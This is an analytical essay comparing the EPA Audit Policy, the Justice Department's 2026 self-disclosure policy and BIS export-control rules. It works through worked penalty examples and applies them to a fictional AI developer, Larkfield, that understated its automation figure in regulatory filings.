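A hypothetical plant installs a $1 million filter two years late. The filter would have cost $50,000 a year to run, and the plant's required return is 8%. The plant gains $166,400 by keeping the $1 million for two years. It also avoids running costs worth $104,000, assuming each bill would have been due at the end of the year and the first year's savings earn a year's interest. The economic benefit is therefore $270,400. In this example, EPA sets the gravity component at $400,000.

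| Outcome | Gravity | Economic benefit | Total | Reduction in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA finds the violation itself | $400,000 | $270,400 | $670,400 | None |
| Plant discloses, missing only systematic discovery | $100,000 | $270,400 | $370,400 | 45% |
| Plant discloses and meets all nine conditions | $0 | $270,400 | $270,400 | 60% |

The "100%" waiver therefore reduces this plant's total bill by 60%. Without an extra penalty for staying silent, disclosing costs less than silence only if the plant estimates its chance of detection at above about 40%, or 55% at the lower rate. The true thresholds are higher, because a plant that stays silent can also keep postponing the $1 million purchase.

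Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, is in nearly the opposite position. It did a $50,000 check six months late, which saved it about $2,000 in interest. A regulator would probably ignore that amount, so Larkfield would pay almost nothing if it met all nine conditions.

Larkfield may have gained much more than $2,000 from the low figure. No law in force requires developers to pay for outside safety reviews based on an automation figure, so the gain was more likely six months of less scrutiny from officials, and nobody can reliably estimate the dollar value of that. If the law did require any developer above 15% automation to pay for a $1 million review each quarter, Larkfield would have saved $2 million by reporting 8% twice. The regulator could then recover that amount in the same way as unpaid running costs, if the legal maximum allowed it.

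EPA can waive the whole gravity component because the economic benefit component still provides some deterrence. An AI regulator that copied the waiver but couldn't measure the developer's gain would forgive the whole penalty. Until automation figures trigger duties that cost developers money, it makes more sense to keep part of the gravity component for everything except clerical errors.

### The nine conditions

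A company gets the full waiver under the Audit Policy if it meets these conditions:

1. The company found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system (its standing arrangements for preventing and catching violations).
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring, sampling or auditing that a law, permit, order or settlement required.
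3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline.
4. It acted before the government or an outsider was likely to expose the violation. A company is normally too late if an agency has started an inspection or investigation or requested information, if somebody has filed a complaint or given notice of a lawsuit, if an employee has reported the violation, or if an agency is about to discover it.
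5. It corrects the violation within 60 days of discovery, certifies in writing that it has done so, and repairs any harm. It can take longer if it notifies EPA in time.
6. It agrees in writing to take steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. The same or a closely related violation has not occurred at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
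8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, did not create what may have been an imminent and substantial danger, and did not break the terms of an order or consent agreement.
9. The company cooperates and gives EPA the information it needs to check the other conditions. It must not hide, destroy or tamper with evidence.

The first condition is meant to make companies check their figures. With a 75% credit alone, Larkfield found it cheaper not to check. With a full waiver, checking costs only the $50,000 for the work, against an expected $100,000 for not checking, so Larkfield checks. But it could then file carelessly without being fined, as long as it audited itself afterwards. EPA limits this by requiring the company to fix the cause and by refusing credit for repeat violations.

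To qualify as an environmental audit, a review must be "systematic, documented, periodic and objective". Larkfield's re-rating was documented, but if the team did it once out of curiosity, it wasn't periodic. Larkfield would then get a 75% discount unless it could show that the re-rating was part of a wider compliance system. A company that wanted the full waiver would have to schedule such reviews in advance.

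The 21 days in the third condition start when any officer, director, employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, regardless of what the employee thought. If a junior analyst at Larkfield had good evidence in the spring that the figure was too low, the deadline could pass before any executive heard about it. This is harsh on the executives, but it stops a company from delaying the deadline by keeping bad news from them.

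Companies can disclose that they "may have" broken the law without admitting that they did, according to EPA's answers to frequently asked questions (EPA, 2021). Larkfield could warn the government within 21 days that two figures may be too low, and use the rest of the 60 days to finish the re-rating. An AI regulator should copy this rule, because an early warning is useful to officials even if the exact figure arrives later.

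A company that has missed the deadline has much less reason to come forward, even though the government would still benefit from knowing about the violation. With a gravity component of $400,000, a company eligible for the 75% reduction saves $300,000 by disclosing on day 21 but has no assured saving on day 22. EPA may treat a late disclosure as evidence of good faith if it later brings a case, but it doesn't promise any particular reduction.

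The repeat bar could cause more trouble for AI developers than for factories. A developer that files quarterly makes 12 filings in three years, and EPA counts a violation that has already earned a discount as a previous violation. The bar targets violations that happen after the company has had notice, so an older error discovered later can still qualify for a discount. When EPA looks for a pattern, it also treats violations that a company finds in one effort and discloses together as one disclosure, which would help Larkfield with its two wrong quarters. But if Larkfield files a new figure next year, improves its logs again and finds that this figure was also too low, it would get no credit, even though the government wants better measurement. Limiting the bar to errors with the same cause would avoid punishing that improvement.

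The exclusion for serious harm would also need care. Large chemical releases are often visible, so EPA can refuse credit for disclosing them and still expect to learn of them. But a badly understated automation figure may leave no trace outside the company. Denying credit for the most harmful understatements would give developers the least reason to correct them. Giving a smaller credit for these errors would be safer than giving none.

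EPA also generally won't recommend criminal charges against companies that meet conditions two to nine, unless senior managers knowingly took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it. It may still recommend charges against individuals. EPA promises not to request audit reports routinely or use them to start an investigation, although it can ask for relevant information if it has independent evidence of a violation. This makes internal audits less risky for companies but doesn't make them secret, and EPA firmly opposes the state laws that keep audit findings from investigators.

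### Errors that a required check finds

EPA's second condition denies a company credit for a violation it finds through a check that the law requires. This conflicts with imposing a duty to check, which is the best remedy for companies that would rather not look for errors.

EPA's voluntariness requirement applies only to discovering a violation, not to reporting it. A company that finds a violation voluntarily can still get credit if another law then requires it to report the violation. So an AI law could require developers to correct wrong filings and still offer credit for doing so.

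The closest parallel to automation reporting is Title V of the Clean Air Act, which covers operating permits for major sources of air pollution. Applicants must make a comprehensive inquiry into their own compliance, and permit holders must certify compliance at least once a year. EPA generally does not count violations that a company finds during this work as voluntarily discovered. It may make an exception if an existing owner finds and discloses the violation well before the permit application and for unrelated reasons.

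How Larkfield would fare under the same approach depends on how its law is worded.

| What the law requires | How Larkfield finds the error | Would the discovery be voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly figure, with no set method of checking it | A team decides to re-rate old tasks | Probably |
| A re-rating of 200 tasks every six months | The required re-rating shows the error | No |
| A yearly certificate that all filings are accurate | Lawyers review old filings before signing | Generally not |
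| A yearly outside audit | The auditor finds the error | No |

The first row could become less favourable if officials argued that a duty to report a figure implies a duty to measure it properly. They could also say that the next filing prompted Larkfield to re-rate its tasks, since it did so a few weeks before that filing was due.

EPA's exclusion makes sense where the government already learns of the violation through required monitoring. Factories that discharge into rivers, for example, must sample their wastewater and report the results to the regulator. The government would gain little by giving them a discount for information it would receive anyway.

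A required re-rating is different if its results stay inside the company, because Larkfield would do the re-rating but keep the result to itself. On the earlier figures, correcting without credit would cost Larkfield the full $1 million, far more than silence would cost on average, even with a doubled penalty.

The law could fix this by requiring developers to submit the results of each check, so that hiding an error would mean falsifying or withholding a second report. Or it could give credit for errors found in required checks, perhaps at the lower rate, since the company didn't volunteer to look. The first option is better if officials have the staff to read the results. Copying EPA's second condition unchanged would be a mistake in a law that requires developers to measure their automation but lets them keep the measurements to themselves.

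### What EPA does with a disclosure

Companies now submit nearly all civil disclosures through eDisclosure, an online system that EPA launched in December 2015. The system sorts disclosures into two categories, the first of which covers certain violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. That law requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they hold and release. The category excludes failures to report chemical releases and violations that gave the company a significant economic benefit. If the company certifies that it meets all the conditions, the system automatically issues a notice that resolves the violation with no civil penalty. EPA spot-checks these cases, and the notice holds only if the disclosure was accurate and complete.

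All other disclosures go into the second category. EPA sends the company a letter acknowledging the disclosure and decides whether it deserves a discount only if the agency later considers bringing a case, so many companies may never get an answer. This saves EPA work, and companies that never get an answer pay no penalty, but it weakens the promise of a known, smaller penalty that is meant to encourage disclosure.

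EPA automated the process because it was struggling to resolve the number of disclosures it received. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA’s System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) concluded that the agency could not ensure that it was screening disclosures effectively for criminal conduct and imminent hazards. According to National Law Review's *EPA Audit Policy Update*, EPA had no national guidance on how to screen submissions and no training specific to the system, and some regional offices thought headquarters was responsible for screening.

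An AI regulator would have little need for this kind of automation, because few developers would be filing. It could read every correction and reply to each by a fixed date. But it would need a confidential channel, which eDisclosure lacks. Companies using EPA's system must leave out confidential business information, and a developer could hardly explain a wrong automation figure without describing its internal tools and staffing.

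In a progress report on the programme, EPA (2021) counts over 10,000 entities that disclosed violations under the policy, at nearly 28,000 facilities, between 1995 and 2020. The online system received between 499 and 622 submissions a year from 2016 to 2020. In an early EPA survey, which covered only companies that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again, and none said they wouldn't. Nobody knows how many companies found violations and didn't disclose them.

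EPA has seldom refused credit on the two grounds for which it gives figures. It reports refusing credit because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times among those nearly 28,000 facilities. In one case a community was evacuated, and in another an employee died. EPA found a pattern of repeat violations across a company's facilities in less than 1% of cases. These figures don't give an overall refusal rate, because they leave out other grounds, such as lateness, for which the online system automatically sends a letter of ineligibility. They also give little information about second-category disclosures on which EPA has never made a decision.

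### Who discloses, and whether they improve

If companies weigh the downsides of disclosure against their chance of getting caught, those that expect an inspection should disclose more. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested this in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), using a dataset they built on facilities' use of the Audit Policy. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny as part of an initiative. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

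This fits the theory, but it also suggests that a credit does not replace inspections. The study did not assign inspections at random, so some of the link may come from regulators choosing to inspect facilities with more to disclose. Short and Toffel also looked at state laws that protect companies that audit themselves. They found some evidence that immunity from penalties encouraged disclosure but none that keeping audit documents secret did, which is another reason not to give AI developers an audit privilege.

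Sarah Stafford reached a similar result in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), which used records of disclosures and enforcement under US hazardous waste rules. Facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose. Stafford also found that facilities were less likely to be inspected after they disclosed, and that those with poor compliance records gained more from this. A facility might therefore disclose partly to avoid inspections.

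An AI developer could use the same trick. Suppose Larkfield is hiding a deliberate understatement that would cost it $1 million if the government found it, and it puts the chance of that at 20%. It then corrects a harmless typing error in another filing without penalty. If the regulator responds by halving its examinations of Larkfield, the expected cost of the hidden understatement falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

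Whether regulators should relax after a disclosure depends on whether disclosers behave better afterward. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared facilities that disclosed with similar facilities that did not, before and after the disclosure. Regulators shifted their attention away from the disclosers, and the disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. On average, the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. However, a company that has already decided to clean up may be more likely to disclose, and a comparison with similar facilities can't fully rule out that explanation. The average is also little help in identifying a developer that uses a small correction to hide a larger inaccuracy. An AI regulator would have so few developers to watch that examining disclosers less often would save little effort, so it should keep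 examining them as before.

The main complaint about the Audit Policy is that it attracts disclosures of trivial violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared self-disclosed violations with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. They found that the typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor, and many involved reporting or record-keeping. Similarly, EPA's later figures show that more than half of the violations disclosed between 1995 and 2020 were failures to report under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. A large number of disclosures may therefore reflect many missing forms, while serious pollution stays hidden.

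One reply is that these forms matter. EPA points out that the public relies on accurate reports to judge risks to health and the environment. Fire crews, for example, may need them to know which chemicals are in a burning warehouse.

For AI developers, the complaint is partly a point in the policy's favor, because an understated automation figure is itself a reporting violation. EPA's experience shows that thousands of companies will disclose paperwork failures if the penalty is small and the process is simple. But admitting to a missed filing is easier than admitting that a figure was misleading, especially when the company benefited from it. The record is encouraging for clerical errors and honest changes in measurement, but it gives much less reason to expect companies to confess to deliberate understatement.

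### What changed in 2025 and 2026

EPA's current policy page still lists the nine conditions, the 100% and 75% reductions and the 21-day deadline, but the agency's approach to enforcement has changed. In December 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, then the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, told civil enforcement staff to begin every case by asking how to achieve compliance as quickly and efficiently as possible. His memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), promotes self-reporting and voluntary audits under the slogan "find and fix" but does not change the Audit Policy's conditions.

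The memo also requires any finding of violation to be "clear and unambiguous" and to follow the best reading of the law. Under a similar standard, an AI regulator would struggle to penalise a developer for an automation figure if the developer could point to a plausible definition that supported it. Developers would then gain little from a credit for correcting such figures.

Lawyers disagree about how lenient EPA has become. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* notes that some analysts see a risk of leniency and less accountability for violations. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) warns companies not to assume enforcement risk has gone. Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* urges them to keep using the Audit Policy despite a "popular perception" that federal enforcement has relaxed.

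That perception matters even if it is wrong, because companies decide whether to disclose based on their own estimate of p. At the 75% rate, with no economic benefit to repay, a company that lowers its estimate from 30% to 10% will switch from disclosing to keeping quiet. Low estimates weaken the full waiver less because disclosure then carries no fine, but legal fees and unwelcome attention could still deter companies from disclosing. A new AI regulator with no record of checking developers' figures would face this problem from the start.

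## Deciding which disclosures are voluntary: the Justice Department policy

EPA asks whether a company found its violation voluntarily, whereas the US Justice Department asks whether the company reported it voluntarily. An AI developer could fail a test like the Justice Department's simply because the law already requires it to correct inaccurate filings.

The test comes from the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy of March 10, 2026. It grew out of a policy that the foreign-bribery unit introduced in 2016. The department extended that earlier policy to its whole Criminal Division in 2018, according to its *Corporate Enforcement* page. The 2026 version applies to every part of the department that prosecutes companies and replaces their separate policies. It excludes only criminal antitrust cases, because they have their own leniency programme.

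The policy covers crimes by companies, whereas most inaccurate automation filings would be civil matters. The most likely federal charge is knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency, which excludes typing errors, changes of definition, facts learned later and ordinary carelessness. A regulator would deal with those cases, but it would still need a definition of a voluntary correction, and the department's is an obvious one to copy.

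The worst version of Larkfield's story shows how the policy works. In that version, an executive saw an estimate near 20% and deliberately filed 8% with a federal agency. A few weeks ago, the team that re-rated the old tasks also found the estimate the executive had seen.

### Three outcomes

The best outcome for Larkfield is a declination, which means the department decides not to prosecute. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* page promises one to a company that voluntarily disclosed the misconduct, cooperated fully, and fixed the problem promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. Those include an especially serious offence, misconduct that was egregious or widespread in the company, severe harm, and a record of earlier crimes. Prosecutors may still decline a case with aggravating circumstances. The company pays no fine but must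 give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims, much as EPA can waive the gravity component and still collect the economic benefit.

A company that cooperated and fixed the problem gets less lenient treatment if its good-faith report didn't qualify as voluntary, which the department calls a "near miss". It normally receives a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges if the company meets certain terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and doesn't require an outside monitor. The fine is 50% to 75% below the low end of the range in the US Sentencing Guidelines. A company whose aggravating circumstances rule out a declination gets the same terms, unless those circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them.

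In all other cases, prosecutors choose the outcome. They can still reduce the fine for a company that kept quiet until they caught it and then cooperated, but by no more than 50%.

The near-miss discount used to be more generous. In May 2025, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* fixed it at 75%. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, expects the new range to make the discount depend on how well a company cooperates and to give its lawyers something to argue about. For a crime whose guideline range starts at $1 million, the fines would be:

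| Outcome | May 2025 policy | March 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | $0 | $0 |
| Near miss | $250,000 | $250,000 to $500,000 |
| No disclosure, but full cooperation once caught | $500,000 or more | $500,000 or more |

At the bottom of the new range, a company that came forward can pay the same fine as one that kept quiet until prosecutors caught it. Under the 2025 policy, the company that came forward paid at most half as much.

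Credit for cooperating after getting caught also makes silence cheaper. If Larkfield puts its chance of detection at 20% and expects the full 50% reduction, silence costs it 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 on average. A near-miss disclosure costs at least $250,000. Even with the 75% discount, a near-miss disclosure is cheaper than silence only if the chance of detection is above 50%. With the 50% discount it is never cheaper. (A company that stays silent also risks a conviction and a monitor, so the fine is only part of the comparison.)

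A declination carries no fine, so Larkfield does better with one than by staying silent, however small the chance of detection, provided it has little profit to give up. Its incentive to disclose therefore depends almost entirely on whether the disclosure counts as voluntary. An AI regulator that also wants developers to make late or imperfect corrections should give a much smaller discount for cooperating after detection than for coming forward.

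### Testing the 8% figure

Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026) lists what the company must show. It must disclose the misconduct in good faith, to the right part of the Justice Department, and within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning of it. It must do so before the department knows about the misconduct and before there is an imminent threat that the misconduct will come out or that the government will investigate. The company must also have had no existing obligation to disclose the misconduct to the department.

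Good faith is largely in Larkfield's control. If it submitted the right figure, 20%, but blamed a change of method and left out the executive's estimate, prosecutors would have good reason to call that bad faith. Larkfield would also fail the requirement to cooperate, because the department expects companies to disclose all the relevant facts about everyone involved. Reporting in bad faith also rules out the near-miss discount, which a company can still get if it reports late or after prosecutors already know.

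Larkfield can't be sure whether the department already knows. Nobody outside has asked about the figure, but an employee could have contacted prosecutors without telling anyone. A company can also lose credit for a disclosure if the government is already investigating something related. Gaskin (2026) reviewed nearly two dozen enforcement actions in *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure*, written for the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. In one, Walmart disclosed misconduct in Brazil, China and India before the government had learned of it independently, but received no disclosure credit because the government was already investigating related conduct in Mexico.

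If prosecutors took the same approach to automation filings, Larkfield could lose credit for disclosing errors in its second-quarter filing because the government was already inquiring into the first quarter. Larkfield would then have less reason to check its other filings, just when the government was most likely to doubt them. A civil rule could avoid this by judging each filing separately, unless the government's questions about one filing would obviously lead investigators to the errors in the others.

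On the facts so far, Larkfield faces no imminent threat of exposure. That would be less clear if an outside audit were due next month, as will happen every year in Illinois from 2028. A company that discloses an error the week before an audit may have found it while preparing, or may have known about it for a year and disclosed it only because the audit was close. Both companies could fail the department's test, because it depends on how close the threat of exposure is.

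A company can also lose disclosure credit if journalists or former employees reveal the misconduct first. In Gaskin's review, the software company SAP lost the credit because South African investigative reports had already made the bribery allegations public. SAP earned a different credit because it began cooperating immediately, but it still paid $119 million in criminal penalties. A spirits company lost disclosure credit because a former employee had copied American and Indian authorities into an email about the misconduct.

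Promptness is the vaguest element. The department sets no number of days, and the May 2025 text puts the burden on the company to show that it was quick enough. Gaskin found nine cases in which companies received credit for timely disclosure, but the time to disclosure can be measured in only two. In one, the company disclosed within three months of identifying possible misconduct and within hours of confirming it. In the other, the board notified the government within two weeks of learning about the issue. The chemicals company Albemarle waited more than nine months after confirming misconduct to disclose it, and prosecutors treated that as too late.

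Larkfield found the problem a few weeks ago, so it would probably pass if it reported now, even with its investigation unfinished. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Self-Reporting Under New CEP* describes a company, Balt SAS, that disclosed during its own investigation and then cooperated fully. The department found no aggravating circumstances in that case.

But it isn't clear when the period starts. None of the letters Gaskin reviewed specifies whether it runs from the first allegation, the end of a preliminary inquiry or confirmation. Larkfield has waited for months if the period started with the junior analyst's warning in the spring. If it started when the executive knew, Larkfield was late from the day it filed, and the same would be true of every company whose own managers committed the crime.

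EPA's 21-day deadline is harsher on a company that needs time to investigate, but the company knows how long it has. A fixed deadline is better for quarterly figures that lose their value quickly. The Justice Department handles cases ranging from bribery to health care fraud, so it has more reason to keep its standard flexible than a regulator with one kind of filing.

### When an employee has already reported

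Suppose the junior analyst tells Larkfield's managers about the executive's estimate on April 1 and tells the department on April 10. Larkfield would normally be too late, because prosecutors already know, but the policy makes an exception for whistleblowers. Larkfield can still get a declination if it meets the other conditions and reports as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than July 30, 120 days after the analyst's internal report.

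Under the May 2025 policy, the company had the full 120 days to report. Requiring it to report sooner where "reasonably practicable" makes the exception less useful to a company that wants to wait, though the company can still argue that reporting sooner was not reasonably practicable.

Without the exception, a company would lose its chance of a declination as soon as an employee called the department, and might then see little reason to come forward. EPA's policy has that problem. The department's rule also gives companies a reason to take internal complaints seriously, because any complaint could start the 120 days.

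A period of 120 days is too long for a developer that files every three months. Larkfield's next filing would be due before the period ended, and Larkfield would have to either repeat the 8% figure or report 20% without explaining the increase. An AI regulator that copied the exception should end the period at the next filing date or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first.

### When the law already requires a correction

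A company already legally required to correct wrong filings may struggle to show that its correction was voluntary. The difficulty depends on the exact obligation. Under the May 2025 text, the question is whether the company had a "preexisting obligation to disclose the misconduct to the Department of Justice", and Davis Polk describes the 2026 element in nearly the same way. A duty to send a corrected figure to an AI regulator does not require the company to tell prosecutors anything, so Larkfield could argue that its report to the department was still voluntary.

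Larkfield could also argue that correcting a number is different from disclosing misconduct. A law might require it to replace 8% with 20% but not to reveal that an executive had seen the higher estimate. Disclosing the executive's role would then be voluntary. That argument is weaker if the law also requires companies to explain why the old figure was wrong, as a useful correction rule would.

The conflict is much greater if an AI regulator copies the department's definition and substitutes itself for the department. Every developer with a duty to correct would then already be obliged to disclose to that regulator, so no correction would qualify for credit. Larkfield would owe the full $1 million if it corrected, as it would for an error found in a required check, and that is far more than it would pay on average if it stayed silent. The duty to correct could therefore lead to fewer corrections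 than a credit without a duty.

A reasonable argument for the department's approach is that a government shouldn't have to reward a company for information the law already requires it to provide. But that argument doesn't work well for figures that only the company can check. A rule for automation figures could avoid the conflict by leaving this element out of its definition, as EPA's policy does.

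### Telling another agency first

Under the 2026 policy, a disclosure made only to a federal regulator, a state or local government, or a civil enforcement agency generally does not qualify as voluntary self-disclosure. A developer that corrects a wrong filing only with the agency that received it would therefore generally not qualify, even though writing to that agency is the natural first step. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* notes that such a disclosure, if made in good faith, may still qualify "if appropriate under the circumstances". If it does not, prosecutors may count it as cooperation or as part of fixing the problem, according to Paul, Weiss.

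This creates a problem for Larkfield if it corrects the figure with the AI regulator on Monday and the regulator passes the file to prosecutors on Wednesday, because the department already knows by the time Larkfield's lawyers call on Friday. A careful lawyer would advise Larkfield to tell the regulator and the department on the same day, though a more cautious one might advise it to hold back the correction until the lawyers had worked out whether anybody committed a crime. Officials would go on using the wrong figure during that delay.

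Companies with other kinds of violation face the same choice, since agencies such as the Commerce Department, which handles export controls, run their own disclosure programmes (White & Case, 2026). The Justice Department has solved a smaller version of this problem internally with a rule, quoted by Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, that a good-faith disclosure to one part of the department still counts if another part later takes the case. An AI regulator could ask the Justice Department for a similar arrangement, so that a correction filed with the regulator also counted as a disclosure to prosecutors on the same date.

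### Who has received a declination

Few companies have received declinations. The Criminal Division's Fraud Section, which has issued most of them, issued three in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*. The National Security Division had its own, stricter policy until March 2026. Fagell and colleagues report that the division reached only four public resolutions under that policy in a decade, three of which included a declination.

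One of those declinations went to the private equity firm White Deer in 2025. Unicat, a company it had recently acquired, had unlawfully sold chemical catalysts to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba. Unicat itself received a non-prosecution agreement. The other two declinations went to the biochemical company MilliporeSigma and the nonprofit Universities Space Research Association, which Fagell and colleagues regard as victims of fraud by their own employees. Neither organisation had gained anything from the violations, so these two cases give little guidance to an ordinary company that profited from breaking the law.

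A case from July 2026 is closer to Larkfield's. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Declines To Prosecute Optometry Company Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes Campus Eye, which handled billing for an eye-care practice. Prosecutors allege that its founder and chief executive paid doctors for referrals and billed for unnecessary eye tests. He allegedly caused about $3.4 million in fraudulent claims to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and Medicare paid about $1 million. The company disclosed the scheme, and the department declined to prosecute it in return for a $1 million repayment but separately announced charges against the founder.

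The department credited Campus Eye with a timely disclosure even though its chief executive had allegedly run the scheme for more than a year while in charge. A guilty manager's knowledge therefore does not seem to make a company's disclosure late by itself. Davis Polk notes that the 2026 policy also no longer treats senior executives' involvement as an aggravating circumstance. EPA's policy is stricter on this point.

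Larkfield could therefore receive a declination for a lie that its own executive told, but the executive could not, because the policy protects only companies. The board would have a strong reason to report the lie, and the executive would have an equally strong reason to stop the board. A credit for the company is likely to work only if the people who decide whether to report did not approve the false figure. A regulator could require the board, or a committee of it, to receive the results of every check on the automation figure.

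### Too uncertain or too generous

Lawyers for companies mostly complain that the reward is hard to predict. Fagell and colleagues point out that the policy doesn't explain how prosecutors will judge the "nature and seriousness" of an offence, so the National Security Division could treat nearly every export crime as too serious for a declination. Companies may wait to see declinations in typical cases before they disclose, but the division can't issue any until companies disclose. Michael Harper of the law firm K&L Gates told The Washington Times (2026) that local prosecutors also keep flexibility in deciding what counts as voluntary.

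Even modest uncertainty about getting a declination can remove the financial incentive to disclose. Suppose Larkfield expects no fine if it gets a declination and a $500,000 fine if it falls short and receives the smallest near-miss discount. Silence still costs $100,000 on average. Larkfield would then have a financial reason to disclose only if it put its chance of a declination above 80%.

The department has tried to answer this complaint. Earlier versions of the Criminal Division's policy offered companies that met the conditions only a presumption of a declination. When the policy was revised in May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the division, said these companies would receive one. Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Announces Leniency and Potential Declination for Companies That Self-Disclose* reports that he called this "a clear path". The 2026 policy also directs prosecutors to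 tell companies as soon as practicable whether they qualify, and to explain in each agreement why the company received its credit. These steps shorten the wait after a company discloses, but it still has to disclose before it learns whether it qualifies.

Other critics think the department is too lenient. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, an older report by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists 38 corporations, nine of which faced new criminal enforcement within a year and a half of leaving an earlier leniency agreement. The report covers such agreements in general, so it can't show whether companies that report themselves are more or less likely to offend again.

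The Justice Department replies that leniency towards companies helps it pursue guilty individuals quickly and compensate victims. In its press release on the 2026 policy, it also argues that the approach deters crime without unduly burdening American businesses. Campus Eye supports the claim about individuals and victims, since prosecutors recovered the money and charged the founder. An understated automation figure is a harder case, because there may be no money to recover and no identifiable victim to compensate. If Larkfield received a declination, any penalty for the company would have to come from the civil regulator.

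## Penalising silence and sorting minor from serious errors: export controls

A company that hides a violation from EPA or the Justice Department loses the discount it could have received for disclosing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive goods and technology, can also increase the penalty if a company hides a serious violation. BIS added this rule to its regulations in September 2024, along with a quick procedure for disclosing minor errors.

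### Two tracks for disclosures

BIS's rule *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) separates "minor or technical" violations from significant ones. A violation is minor if it involves no aggravating factors, such as wilfulness, managers' knowledge or harm to national security. Examples include an immaterial error on an export form and records lost in a flood. A company can describe such violations in a short email, list them in a spreadsheet, and report all those from the preceding quarter together. BIS generally replies within 60 days of the final submission with either a warning or a notice that it will take no action.

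For a significant violation, the company must notify BIS as soon as possible, review its past exports (BIS recommends going back five years) and send a full account within 180 days. The account explains how the violations happened and names everyone involved, and an official certifies that it is true. If the account arrives on time, BIS treats everything in it as disclosed on the day of the first notice, even violations that the notice didn't mention.

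That date matters because a company gets no credit if a federal agency has already learned much the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. Both conditions must be met, so a tip that nobody has acted on doesn't disqualify the company, though it could under the Justice Department's policy.

An AI regulator should not copy the 180-day period, because a developer would owe up to two more quarterly filings in that time. It could ask for the corrected number within a few weeks and allow longer for the explanation. It should also limit credit to the filings named in the first notice. Otherwise a developer could write that "some figures may be wrong" and claim credit for whatever it found later.

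Quarterly bundling would suit AI developers better, because they could attach a list of small corrections to each new filing. But companies decide for themselves which errors are minor, and one might list a serious understatement among 30 typos. BIS tells companies that are unsure whether an error is minor to use the longer procedure, and it can demand a full account if it suspects aggravating factors.

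The regulation is also unclear about which violations are minor. Its text refers to aggravating factors "as defined in section III(A)" of the penalty guidelines, where Factor A covers only wilful or reckless violations, but BIS's introduction to the rule refers to aggravating factors in general. On the narrower reading, a careless error with serious consequences counts as minor.

Automation figures would raise a similar problem. If a faulty formula caused Larkfield's 12-point understatement, the mistake was clerical but had a large effect on officials. A size threshold would help. For example, the regulator could require a full account of any error above two percentage points, whatever its cause.

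### The base penalty with and without disclosure

BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* sets ceilings for the base penalty. The ceiling is the value of the goods for an ordinary violation and the legal maximum for an "egregious" (particularly serious) one. The legal maximum for each violation is $364,992 (the 2024 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the goods, whichever is greater. If the company disclosed the violation itself, either ceiling is halved.

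Between February 2021 and October 2022, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries sent 74 shipments of silicon wafers, worth $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), a data-entry error caused the shipments. GlobalFoundries' system listed its customer as the recipient instead of the firm that received the wafers, so the screening software never checked that firm.

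BIS published the value of each shipment. For 51 of them, the maximum is $364,992 each, and for the other 23 it is twice the value. Adding these up gives the following ceilings for the base penalty:

| | GlobalFoundries discloses | BIS finds out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $8.6 million | $17.1 million |
| Egregious | $24.3 million | $48.5 million |

GlobalFoundries disclosed the shipments and paid $500,000 (BIS, 2024), about 6% of the lowest ceiling. Halving the ceiling accounts for only about half of the gap between $17.1 million and what the company paid. The rest depended on BIS's judgement of matters such as cooperation and intent, which a company can't predict with confidence before it discloses. Disclosure may not lower the base penalty either, because the halving applies only to the ceiling. For an ordinary violation involving $1 million of goods, BIS could set a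 base penalty of $400,000 with or without disclosure.

The 2024 rule made penalties harder to predict. BIS removed percentages from the guidelines, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation, because companies had wrongly assumed they were entitled to them. It also removed dollar caps. The maximum base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation involving $100 million of goods rose from $125,000 to $50 million, 400 times as high. The old cap was far too low to deter a large exporter, but removing it also meant that companies that disclose violations could face much larger penalties.

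An inaccurate automation filing involves no goods to value, so an AI regulator would need another starting point for setting the penalty. When a transaction's value is unclear, BIS can consider what the company gained from it, but Larkfield's gain would be too hard to measure. A fixed amount per inaccurate filing would be simpler.

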